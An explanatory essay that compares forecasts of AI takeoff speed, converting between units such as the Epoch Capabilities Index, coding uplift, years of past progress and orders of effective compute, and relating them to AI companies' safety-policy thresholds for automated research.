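The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score. It can cover a wider range of ability than any single test because researchers can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scored 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 150, so the zero point has no special meaning.

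According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Models without reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year. Individual scores are less certain than the trend. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro in Epoch AI's data runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a width equal to about half a year of progress at the current rate.

A single index also hides differences between skills. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Someone predicting when AI will automate coding might therefore rank the two models in the opposite order.

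The AI Futures Project connects the ECI to effective compute with a straight line:

ECI = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(effective compute)

In August 2026, the project took the current ECI to be 161 and its growth to be 15 points a year. These two values determine *a* and *b*. The line must pass through 161 at today's effective compute, and *b* must convert the current annual growth in effective compute into 15 points. Each order of magnitude of effective compute therefore always adds the same number of points.

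This makes the disputed growth rate of effective compute less important. If a forecaster underestimates how fast effective compute is growing, *b* will be too high by the same proportion, and the predicted ECI for next year will still be 15 points higher than this year's. The mistake matters only when the forecaster uses the line to estimate the effect of changing one input, such as how much a developer would lose by having fewer chips.

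The history of the index gives some reason to doubt the line. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. If the line had the same slope before and after, the growth of effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude per year, must also have sped up by 90%. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so if efficiency was growing threefold a year before the change, it would have had to grow about 34-fold a year afterwards. That is within Ho's interval but far above the central guess. The slope may instead have changed when developers began to rely on reasoning and reinforcement learning, and it could change again during a takeoff.

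### Coding uplift

Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the AI Futures Project extrapolates the uplift minus 1, which it expects to grow roughly exponentially until shortly before the AC. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and 20 when the AC arrives, so the uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19. At his median doubling time of five months, that takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the AC in about May 2028.

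| Input changed | New value | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | | May 2028 |
| Current uplift | 4 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift | 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift at AC | 32 | September 2028 |

The lowest current uplift in the table is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, and the highest is the average from Anthropic's staff survey. The dates span less than three years, much less than the 21 years that one assumption about time horizons can produce. The final row uses the AC uplift from the project's full model, which is 32. The project thinks this is somewhat too high, because the model doesn't account for companies being able to use AI for coding tasks in less efficient ways than people would.

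The doubling time is the weakest input. Surveys of Anthropic's employees put uplift at 1.25 for one model and 4 for another released seven months later, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The second model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually capable for its date, and correcting for this raises the estimate to about 3.5 months. The two uplift figures are also not strictly comparable, because the earlier one is a median for 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

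Outsiders have a little evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. Epoch AI found that people working on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged code representing very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This is consistent with rapidly growing uplift, but it doesn't show how large the uplift is.

A commenter on the August update raised the more basic problem that a company could have an uplift of 20 while its AI still needed a person for some small, essential part of the job. The project's full model addresses this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, and infers the uplift at that point. Brendan Halstead also suspected that AI's judgment and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its technical skill, which would slow the growth of uplift before the AC.

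### Three ways of dating the Automated Coder

The project's August update uses time horizon, coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue to forecast when the AC will arrive. For revenue, the forecasters fit an exponential curve to past revenue and the ECI, then guess the company's revenue when it first has an AC. So far, annualised revenue has increased tenfold with every 15-point rise in the ECI. If the ECI rises 15 points a year, revenue would grow tenfold each year, but the forecasters expect growth to slow soon and use medians of 5 to 7 times a year. Each further tenfold increase would then take about 18 to 21 points.

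Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on things other than ability, such as profit margins and how much compute the company devotes to serving customers. Time horizon is easier to measure than uplift and reflects coding ability more directly than revenue does. The forecasters give uplift the most weight because they have a clearer idea of what its value would be when the AC arrives and because it seems to grow more steadily with effective compute.

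All three methods gave similar dates, which the project found somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo was struck by the agreement because he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce. He became slightly more confident and set his own date only one month earlier than the model's, based on a separate comparison with AI 2027. The project judged that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed in that scenario. If progress continued at 75%, the AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

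The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate forecasts would be. Each method estimates how capable AI must be to count as an AC, and the same simulation then predicts when AI will become that capable. If the simulation has AI improving too quickly, all three dates will be too early. The same few people also chose the inputs for every method. They tried not to look at the results first, but Eli Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift calculation before choosing his uplift estimates. The project acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

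## Years of past progress

Forecasters can also measure takeoff in years of past progress, where one year is the advance AI made in an average recent year from compute and software together. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used this unit in an August 2025 paper for Forethought. They took an average year to be a tenfold rise in the effective compute used to develop AI, so three years of progress is a factor of 1,000. For comparison, developers took about three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT and about three more to get from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

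A year of past progress is usually a larger advance than a human-only year, because it also includes gains from buying more chips and hiring more researchers.

### Why three years of progress takes six years of software

Forethought assumes that software and compute have each supplied half of recent AI progress. On a logarithmic scale, half of a tenfold yearly rise is a factor of √10, or about 3.2, so an ordinary year combines 3.2 times as much compute with software that is 3.2 times better.

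The simulations hold compute fixed, so software alone has to supply the factor of ten that counts as one year of progress. At its old pace of about 3.2 times a year, software would take two years to improve that much. Three years of progress is a factor of 1,000, which would take software six years at that pace. To fit that into one year, software has to improve six times as fast as it used to.

The six-year figure assumes that software and compute contribute equally to progress. In Epoch AI's trends from early 2025, compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Software's share is then 44%, and matching three years of overall progress would take 6.8 years' worth of software progress. Anson Ho guesses that efficiency grows tenfold a year. Combined with fivefold growth in compute, that raises software's share to 59% and reduces the software progress needed to 5.1 years' worth.

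### The feedback loop

Forethought's simulation starts when a company puts ASARA to work on AI research. ASARA is Forethought's version of AI that can replace every human researcher. Each improvement in software then adds to the company's AI labour. More labour can partly make up for the fixed supply of compute, so a shortage of chips slows research but doesn't stop it.

The simulation proceeds one doubling of software at a time, with a rule for how long the next doubling takes:

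next doubling time = current doubling time × 2ᵏ, where *k* = *p*(1/*r* − 1)

The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The other parameter, *p*, describes how much extra labour helps, given that researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work and compete for compute. The median of *p* is about 0.3.

At the median *r* of 1.2, each doubling of software doubles the AI labour, which makes research 23% faster. It also uses up ideas, which makes the next doubling about 19% harder. As a result, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. Progress speeds up only if *r* is above 1. If *r* is 0.4, the bottom of Forethought's range, each doubling takes 37% longer than the last, and if it is 3.6, the top of the range, each takes 14% less time.

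These rates hold only at the start, because software can't improve forever. Forethought subtracts a constant amount from *r* after every doubling, so that *r* reaches zero when software hits its limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the distance to that limit. The median distance is 11 years of progress, so the acceleration ends after less than two years of progress, and research then slows down.

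### Where the inputs come from

The first input is how much faster software improves as soon as the company deploys ASARA. Forethought samples this speedup from a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. The surveys that Kokotajlo and Lifland also used suggest 10 to 28 times. A simple calculation from the model's equations gives about 15, because having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8, and having each of them think 30 times faster multiplies that by another 5.5. Extra speed helps more than extra researchers because one fast researcher doesn't duplicate their own work. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median than these estimates because weaker AI systems will probably have found many of the easy improvements before ASARA arrives.

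They reached the median for *r* through a series of adjustments to one measurement.

| Consideration | *r* after adjustment |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for the efficiency of training computer vision models | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after their initial training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware on which new algorithms become useful | 1.7 |
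| Returns get worse in the years before ASARA | 1.2 |

Every adjustment to *r* is larger than the gap between the final estimate of 1.2 and the threshold of 1. Without the first adjustment, which doubles *r*, the estimate would be about 0.6, and software progress would slow down from the moment ASARA arrived. Forethought samples *r* evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about 58% of its simulations start above 1. The original measurement covers image classification programs, and most of the adjustments are judgment calls.

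The distance to the limits of software is the least certain input. A person learns everything they know using perhaps 10²⁴ operations in the brain. If training ASARA takes 10²⁸, it is four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, though Forethought allows for anything from two to six. People probably don't learn at the limit of efficiency either. By Davidson and Houlden's rough count, a brain has about 100,000 connections for each piece of data it receives in 30 years, whereas language models get the best results with far more data per connection. Applying the same rule to brains suggests that learning could be another four to five orders of magnitude more efficient. After adding guesses about better data and learning algorithms, Davidson and Houlden put the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond ASARA, or 6 to 16 years of past progress.

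### The results

Forethought ran the simulation many times with different input values and rounded the results to 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%. The table gives its more exact figures. The last column shows what the initial speed-up alone would achieve if the pace then stayed constant and software had no limit.

| Progress | Time allowed | Full simulation | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 1 year | 56% | 60% |
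| 10 years or more | 1 year | 17% | 17% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Making three years of progress in one year requires a software speed-up of 6, and the initial speed-up exceeds that in 60% of samples. Making ten years of progress requires a speed-up of 20, which the initial speed-up exceeds in 17% of samples. So the feedback loop hardly changes the one-year results. It makes some simulations much faster and others slower, and these effects roughly cancel over a year. Someone who accepts the initial speed-ups but expects AI research to hit diminishing returns should still agree with the paper's best-known number.

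The four-month results depend much more on feedback. Ten years of progress in four months requires an average speed-up of 60, almost twice the highest initial value, so it can happen only if progress accelerates greatly after ASARA arrives.

In a single run at the median values, the first full year brings about 4.4 years of progress, which is less dramatic than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests. Forethought assumes that software had been doubling every three months, so with a speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days. The pace peaks at 10 to 11 times the old one after about 15 doublings, then declines. Three years of progress takes a little over seven months.

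Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times faster and possibly more than 10 times faster, but not 30 times faster without a major new paradigm. The upper limit follows from their inputs, which leave at most 16 years of progress to be made in any simulation.

They also tried starting the simulation before ASARA, with help from AI building up over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%, though they think this was probably because this version used more favourable values of *r* and a longer distance to the limits. Allowing for retraining time made little difference.

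### What counts as a doubling of software

The three-month doubling time seems to contradict the rest of the paper. If software accounts for half of a tenfold yearly increase on a log scale, it improves 3.2-fold a year and doubles about every seven months.

This is because Forethought measures software in two ways. The 3.2-fold figure is for training efficiency, which is how little compute a developer needs to train an AI of a given ability. The three-month figure is for research labour. Software "doubles" in this sense when it improves enough to add as much research labour as running twice as many copies of the company's AI on the same chips would.

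A doubling of training efficiency is worth more than one doubling of labour, because the developer can train a more capable AI that also costs less to run than an equally capable one would have before. Small machine learning experiments suggest the total benefit is about 1.7 doublings of labour, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2. They also estimate that training efficiency doubles every six months once improvements made after initial training are included, so software measured as labour doubles every three months. The difference between six months and seven comes from rounding, since effective compute would grow 16-fold a year rather than 10-fold if efficiency and compute both doubled every six months.

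Converting the results into orders of magnitude requires distinguishing research labour from training efficiency. Six years of software progress is 24 three-month doublings, which multiply research labour by about 17 million. Training efficiency rises only about a thousandfold over the same six years, or about four thousandfold if it doubles every six months. Someone who mistook the 17 million for a gain in effective compute would count more than seven years of past progress instead of three.

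Replacing the three months with seven would not fix the model, because the same exchange rate between efficiency and labour also doubles *r* in the second row of the table of adjustments. A critic who thinks greater ability is worth less than Davidson and Houlden assume would need to both lengthen the doubling time and lower *r*. Davidson and Houlden estimate *r* at 1 to 2 when they count only improvements that let a company run more copies, not gains in ability. That estimate isn't directly comparable with 1.2 because it omits the later deductions for fixed hardware and worsening returns.

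### Pace thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies use similar units in their policies on when to strengthen precautions. In February 2026, Anthropic set one threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. According to Anthropic (2026), the wording could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity, so in April the company specified that it meant progress in AI's overall capabilities.

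Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, no longer mentions 2018 to 2024. A company using it compares the pace of progress with two baselines: the pace it would have expected without significant help from AI, and the fastest pace it has kept up without such help over at least three generations of models. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as both. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic can also meet the threshold by building models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

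Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI's help keeps the pace constant. AI is then doubling the pace of progress, although progress doesn't visibly accelerate. In the July version, Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because whatever is slowing progress might continue to offset AI's help.

The same number of "years in one year" can require different speed-ups in research, depending on whether compute keeps growing. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Forethought uses the same even split and nearly the same yearly total. Two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold increase. In the policy's example, compute still grows threefold, so algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three times their old pace, as in Cotra's calculation.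 In Forethought's simulation, compute is fixed, so algorithms would have to improve at four times their old pace.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 used a higher multiple and a later baseline. It set its critical threshold for self-improvement at AI that produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, which amounts to five years of progress at the 2024 pace in one year. Google DeepMind's framework has used a multiple of the pace from 2020 to 2024.

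### What Anthropic reported in 2026

Anthropic's assessments changed considerably during the year. In February, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, but wrote that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed it. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey with too few respondents and questions that were not detailed enough.

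Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version of the report as less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR, which had access to the private report, calculated 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July may already have crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

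Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind METR's later estimate that the pace of progress had doubled. METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the latest year contained almost two years of past progress. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because earlier results had understated the ability of Anthropic's models.

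METR roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. These central figures fall short of the July threshold. If a fifth of the rise from 1 to 1.9 had other causes, progress without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old pace, and AI would have raised it by a factor of only 1.6. But the uncertainty in both figures is easily large enough to put that factor above 2. Cotra read the same assessment as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

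Anthropic gave two apparently different answers in November. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks), dated 9 November, it said it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to this decision, citing METR's estimate. On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share offering, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because the card is about one model and the filing is about the company's progress.

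The threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration because, by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is months old. However, outsiders can't check an expectation the way METR checked past scores. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and Anthropic had METR withhold forecasts for future models from its published assessment.

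### The moving reference period

The amount of progress in "a year of past progress" depends on which years the forecaster averages, because the pace has changed. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The recent trend of about 14 points a year therefore implies a trend of about 7.4 points a year before then.

If a developer's best model gains 14 points in a year, that is one year of progress at the pace since 2024, but 1.9 years at the earlier, slower pace. If the slower pace was typical of 2018 to 2024, ordinary progress in 2025 would have almost reached the doubling in Anthropic's February wording, whether or not AI was the cause. Similarly, METR's estimate of 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 would become about 3.6 times the earlier pace if Anthropic's earlier models had followed the same trend as the index.

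A baseline that keeps moving forward can instead hide an acceleration. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged the model's ability to speed up the company's research to be in line with current trends. If those trends already include a growing contribution from AI, a model can be in line with them and still be part of a large acceleration. A developer that always compared this year with last year could double its pace every three years without ever reporting a doubling, because each year would be only 26% faster than the one before.

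Anthropic's July wording avoids this by fixing the baseline at the fastest sustained pace without significant AI help, but someone still has to decide when the help became significant. If AI tools were already contributing noticeably in early 2025, the baseline period should end before then, which would probably make the baseline pace slower and the threshold easier to reach.

Forethought's forecast also has a fixed baseline, since it measures ASARA's initial speed-up against software progress from 2020 to 2024. If overall progress has already doubled by the time ASARA arrives, a year containing three years of progress at the 2020–2024 pace would be only 1.5 times as fast as the year before, and people working at the company might not experience it as an explosion.

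## Converting forecasts to a common scale

A reader can put takeoff forecasts on a common scale in four steps:

1. Choose one start point and one end point.
2. Add or remove stages until every forecast covers that stretch and no more.
3. Match the conditions, above all whether compute grows.
4. Convert the unit.

Unit conversion comes last because the conversion rate depends on the other choices. For example, software improving at its old pace takes about two years to produce one year of past progress if compute is fixed, but only one if compute is growing.

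AI 2027's forecast, the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model and Forethought's simulation overlap most in the period from the superhuman coder (SC) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast for AI 2027 covers exactly this period, with a median of 13 months. The AI Futures Project usually starts from the weaker Automated Coder, but it also gives a distribution for the time from SC to ASI, which readers can use instead of subtracting medians.

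Forethought starts from ASARA, which it places close to SC, but its simulation has no end point. To add one, a reader has to decide how many years of past progress separate ASARA from ASI. This requires translating orders of magnitude of effective compute into levels of ability that no human has, which is the hardest step in the conversion.

### From orders of magnitude to ability

Ryan Greenblatt attempted this conversion in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* in June 2025. He expected software to improve by about six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI fully automates AI research, and wanted to know what a developer would gain from that improvement.

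A developer can use better software to run more copies of an AI, run them faster or make them more capable. Greenblatt guessed that, in one feasible mix, each order of magnitude of software improvement would bring 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold improvement in rank. Going from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement in rank. For an AI that already beats everyone, a tenfold improvement is like choosing the best person from ten Earths instead of one.

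Over six orders of magnitude, the number of copies rises 729-fold, which Greenblatt rounds to 1,000, and speed rises about fourfold. Rank improves 64 million-fold, or nearly eight orders of magnitude. In his example, a company starts with 20,000 copies that work 50 times faster than people, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. It ends with 20 million copies that work 200 times faster than people and rank seven orders of magnitude above the best human AI researcher.

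Forethought converted these ranks into a lead over the best human. It assumed that the median technical employee at a leading AI company ranks about 1,000th in the world, so the gap between the median and the best is three orders of magnitude in rank. Eight orders of magnitude is about 2.7 times that gap, which Forethought describes as a lead about three times as big as the top expert's lead over the median expert. This assumes that the AI starts level with the top expert. From Greenblatt's starting point, which is one order of magnitude lower, the lead would be about 2.3 times the gap.

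A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) needs a lead of two gaps. If six orders of magnitude of effective compute produce a lead of three gaps, and the lead grows evenly with each order, a lead of two gaps takes four orders. The three-gap figure is rounded. Two gaps equal six orders of magnitude in rank, and each order of magnitude of effective compute adds about 1.3 orders of rank, so the unrounded answer is about 4.6 orders of effective compute.

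### Testing the even lead

Greenblatt himself doubts that rank is the right scale above the human range. He estimates that the best Go program anyone could now train with 10²⁵ operations would have three to eight orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first program to beat the best human. He thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and that a 20-fold improvement in rank per order of magnitude understates such gains.

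He therefore prefers standard deviations, and guesses that ability rises by about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, with the same gains in copies and speed. Each further standard deviation improves a person's rank by a larger factor. In a profession of two million people, going from one standard deviation above the median to two improves a person's rank about sixfold, from 300,000th to 50,000th. Going from three to four improves it more than 40-fold, from 2,700th to 63rd.

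The choice of scale makes a large difference. Six orders of magnitude add 7.2 standard deviations at Greenblatt's preferred rate, while a 64 million-fold improvement in rank, starting from the best person in a profession, adds only about 2.7 standard deviations. Greenblatt thinks rank may still work better near the top of the human range, where measuring in standard deviations would imply faster progress than AI has made historically.

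How far away a SIAR is then depends on which definition a forecaster combines with which scale.

| Method | Gain per order of effective compute | Orders needed for a twofold lead |
|---|---|---|
| Rank, using the rounded threefold lead | Half a gap | 4.0 |
| Rank, without rounding | 20-fold better rank | 4.6 |
| Standard deviations across the whole field | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| AI Futures Project's median inputs | 1.8 times the research taste | 4.6 |
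| Rank, with the December 2025 definition of a SIAR | 20-fold better rank | 13 |

The third row uses Greenblatt's guess that a leading company's median employee is 1.5 standard deviations above the field's median and its best few employees are 4.5 above it. The gap between them is then 3 standard deviations, and a lead of twice that gap is 6.

The fourth row follows from the AI Futures Project's median inputs, in which research taste doubles about once for every four doublings of effective compute. The best researcher has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, so a SIAR has about 14 times the best researcher's. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland raised the assumed rate at which AI's taste improves, which would shorten this step to about 4.2 orders of magnitude.

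The scales in the last row don't match because the December 2025 definition of a SIAR uses standard deviations. If the company's best researcher is one in a thousand, that definition puts a SIAR 17 orders of magnitude higher in rank. If each order of magnitude of effective compute improves rank 20-fold, closing that gap takes 13 orders of magnitude of effective compute.

Four to five orders of magnitude is a reasonable central estimate, but the agreement between the first four rows is weak evidence for it, because two of them use the same guess about rank and Lifland commented on Greenblatt's post before publication. Greenblatt's figure of 1.2 is also based on little data. GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, scored about one standard deviation higher on exams taken by people. Gains on individual exams ranged from 0.5 on the SAT to 1.4 on the verbal part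 of the GRE, a graduate admissions test. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about one standard deviation on competition problems, probably with about ten times as much compute each time.

Other comparisons give much higher rates. The correlation between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per order of magnitude, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4. If the rate is between 1 and 6, a lead of six standard deviations could take from one to six orders of magnitude.

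Redwood Research also describes a method that would not need these comparisons. Once AI can automate AI research, forecasters can look back at how long AI took to get from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few. If it took two years at the old pace of progress, a lead over the best few that is twice as large as that gap should take another four years' worth of progress at that pace. Greenblatt's figure for an ordinary year is 1.2 orders of magnitude, so this is 4.8 orders of magnitude. But if AI crossed the gap in one year while already tripling the pace, the gap equals three years of progress at the old pace, and the lead should take six. In both cases, forecasters still have to assume that progress above the human range resembles progress within it.

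A large lead may also be worth less in some fields than in others. The best AI researchers seem to be far more productive than ordinary ones, which suggests that returns to ability don't stop right at the top of the human range. But Greenblatt thinks they could fall sharply just above that range.

### Three forecasts from superhuman coder to ASI

Forethought used the rank conversion to compare its simulation with AI 2027's forecast. It treated AI 2027's superhuman coder (SC) as equivalent to ASARA and ranked the top human expert about 100 times higher. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) ranks a million times above that expert, so it ranks about 100 million times above ASARA. At Greenblatt's rate, closing that gap takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute, or six years of progress at the past pace. In AI 2027, the median time from SC to SIAR is eight months.

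Forethought assumed that reaching ASI would require another four years of progress, which AI 2027 covers in five more months. That makes AI 2027's median takeoff ten years of progress in 13 months. About a fifth of Forethought's simulations are faster than that, which is where Forethought's figure of about 20% comes from.

The AI Futures Project's comparison with AI 2027 needs no unit conversion because both of its models produce a time from SC to ASI. The 38% figure is the share of simulations using Lifland's inputs in which takeoff was at least as fast as AI 2027's median.

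The same post also reports a different 38%, the share of simulations in which better research taste, without better coding or more compute, would be enough to make each doubling of AI's research speed-up faster than the last. The two figures seem to match by coincidence. Only 17% of the simulations have a feedback loop as strong as AI 2027's, so many of the simulations that match AI 2027's speed presumably rely partly on growing compute and better coding.

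| | AI 2027 | AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | SC (stated) | SC (stated) | ASARA, treated as SC (assumed) |
| End | ASI, 2025 definition (stated) | ASI, newer definition, treated as the same (assumed) | Ten years of past progress (assumed) |
| Compute | Fixed (stated) | Grows (stated) | Fixed (stated) |
| From the best human researcher's level to SIAR | 19 human-only years (stated) | 4.6 orders of magnitude (calculated) | 4.6 orders of magnitude (calculated) |
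| Central time to ASI | 13 months (stated) | More than 13 months (calculated) | Software alone practically never gets there (calculated) |
| Chance of ASI within AI 2027's median time | 50% (calculated) | 38% (stated) | About 20% (stated) |

The entry for Forethought's central time comes from a single model run at Forethought's median inputs. In that run, software makes the six years of progress needed to reach a SIAR in about 28 months. Progress then slows so much as software nears its limit that the tenth year of progress would take longer than recorded history.

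This result depends heavily on compute staying fixed. If compute kept growing at its past rate, it would add about half a year of progress, measured at the past rate, every calendar year. The same run would then reach a SIAR in about 18 months, even ignoring the benefit of more compute for experiments. Compute growth alone would provide the four further years of progress to ASI within eight years. Over the 13 months in AI 2027's forecast, the same adjustment adds only about half a year of progress, compared with the ten years required. Using the same compute assumption across forecasts therefore changes slow takeoffs much more than fast ones, and probably explains only a small part of the difference between 20% and 38%.

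The 38% also includes simulations in which the SC arrives long after 2027. Since earlier arrival is correlated with faster takeoff in the AI Futures Project's model, counting only the simulations in which it arrives in 2027 would probably raise the figure.

The least certain number in Forethought's comparison is the four years of past progress between SIAR and ASI. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that this stage is about 1.5 times as large as the stage from the best human researcher's level to SIAR. If the earlier stage takes 4.6 orders of magnitude, the later one takes about seven, which puts ASI 13 years of past progress beyond ASARA instead of ten. The probability of a takeoff as fast as AI 2027's would then be well below 20% in Forethought's simulations. The limit of software progress in those simulations is equally likely to fall anywhere between 6 and 16 years of past progress, so software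 progress reaches its limit before ten years in 40% of them and before 13 years in 70%.

That limit could be wrong. In the comments on Forethought's paper, one reader asked why a better learning algorithm than the brain's should improve efficiency by only 3 to 30 times, when known physical limits would allow 300 times or 3 million. Davidson replied that this part of the estimate was "especially ungrounded". He had asked people how large the gains might be and had others review the results. He agreed that the range should be much wider, which would put more probability on very dramatic takeoffs. The 20% could therefore be too high if ASI is further away than Forethought assumed, or too low if software can improve further than it assumed.

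### 118 human-only years against a limit of 16

AI 2027's three stages have medians of 4, 19 and 95 human-only years, or 118 in total. Forethought thinks software can improve after ASARA by at most the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of past progress. If both figures measured the same kind of year, AI 2027's takeoff would need at least seven times as much progress as Forethought considers possible.

But a human-only year is an amount of work, which achieves less as ideas become harder to find, whereas a year of past progress is always the same gain in effective compute. The following conversion of AI 2027's stages uses Greenblatt's rate for rank and assumes that equal steps in ability always take equal amounts of effective compute.

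| Stage | Human-only years | Years of past progress | Human-only years for each year of past progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 4 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 6.9 | 14 |
| Total | 118 | 13 | 9 |

The rate at the start is plausible, since a fixed workforce should need somewhat longer than the two years that software would take at its old pace. By the last stage, people would need 14 years to make the same gain, so no single exchange rate would work for the whole takeoff. Applying the average of 9 to the first stage, for example, would give less than half a year of past progress instead of 1.5. The total is also approximate, because it adds medians.

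After conversion, AI 2027's takeoff fits within Forethought's limits, although towards the upper end. Kokotajlo and Lifland also think AI could progress further than it does in that takeoff. They expect AI at the limits of intelligence to be at least 1,000 times better than the top humans at choosing experiments, a skill called research taste. If taste improves 1.8-fold with each order of magnitude of effective compute, a 1,000-fold improvement takes about 12 orders of magnitude beyond the best human, or between 13 and 14 beyond ASARA.

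Other forecasters set very different limits. By default, Epoch AI's GATE model lets software become at most 10,000 times more efficient than it was in 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this far too low and point out that Davidson's 2023 model allowed a trillionfold gain. At Greenblatt's rate, GATE's four orders of magnitude would not be enough to get from the best human researcher's level to a SIAR, so a reader using that default could not convert AI 2027's software-only takeoff.

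### Ratios between doubling times

Forecasters also measure how strongly takeoff accelerates by comparing the lengths of successive doublings. A ratio of 0.7 means each doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, and a ratio above 1 means progress slows down. The AI Futures Project gives about 0.7 for AI 2027 and 1.2 for its own median case. Forethought's median inputs give 0.97, which suggests that it expects almost no acceleration.

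But the AI Futures Project's ratios are for doublings of AI's research speed-up, which it calls uplift, while Forethought's is for doublings of research labour, measured as the number of copies that would do the same amount of good. In Forethought's model, doubling research labour makes research only 23% faster, so it takes about 3.3 doublings of labour to double the uplift. If each doubling of labour takes 0.97 times as long as the one before, each doubling of uplift takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before.

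The same formula gives the ratio for uplift in all three cases:

ratio = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Here *r* stands for the returns to research. Forethought measures these returns in doublings of labour, while the AI Futures Project measures them in doublings of uplift or research taste. Each value of *r* still gives the right ratio within its own model.

| | Returns to research, *r* | Published or direct ratio | Ratio for doublings of uplift |
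|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 1.56 to 2.77 | About 0.7 | 0.64 to 0.78 |
| Forethought, median inputs | 1.2 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| AI Futures Project, median case | 0.79 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

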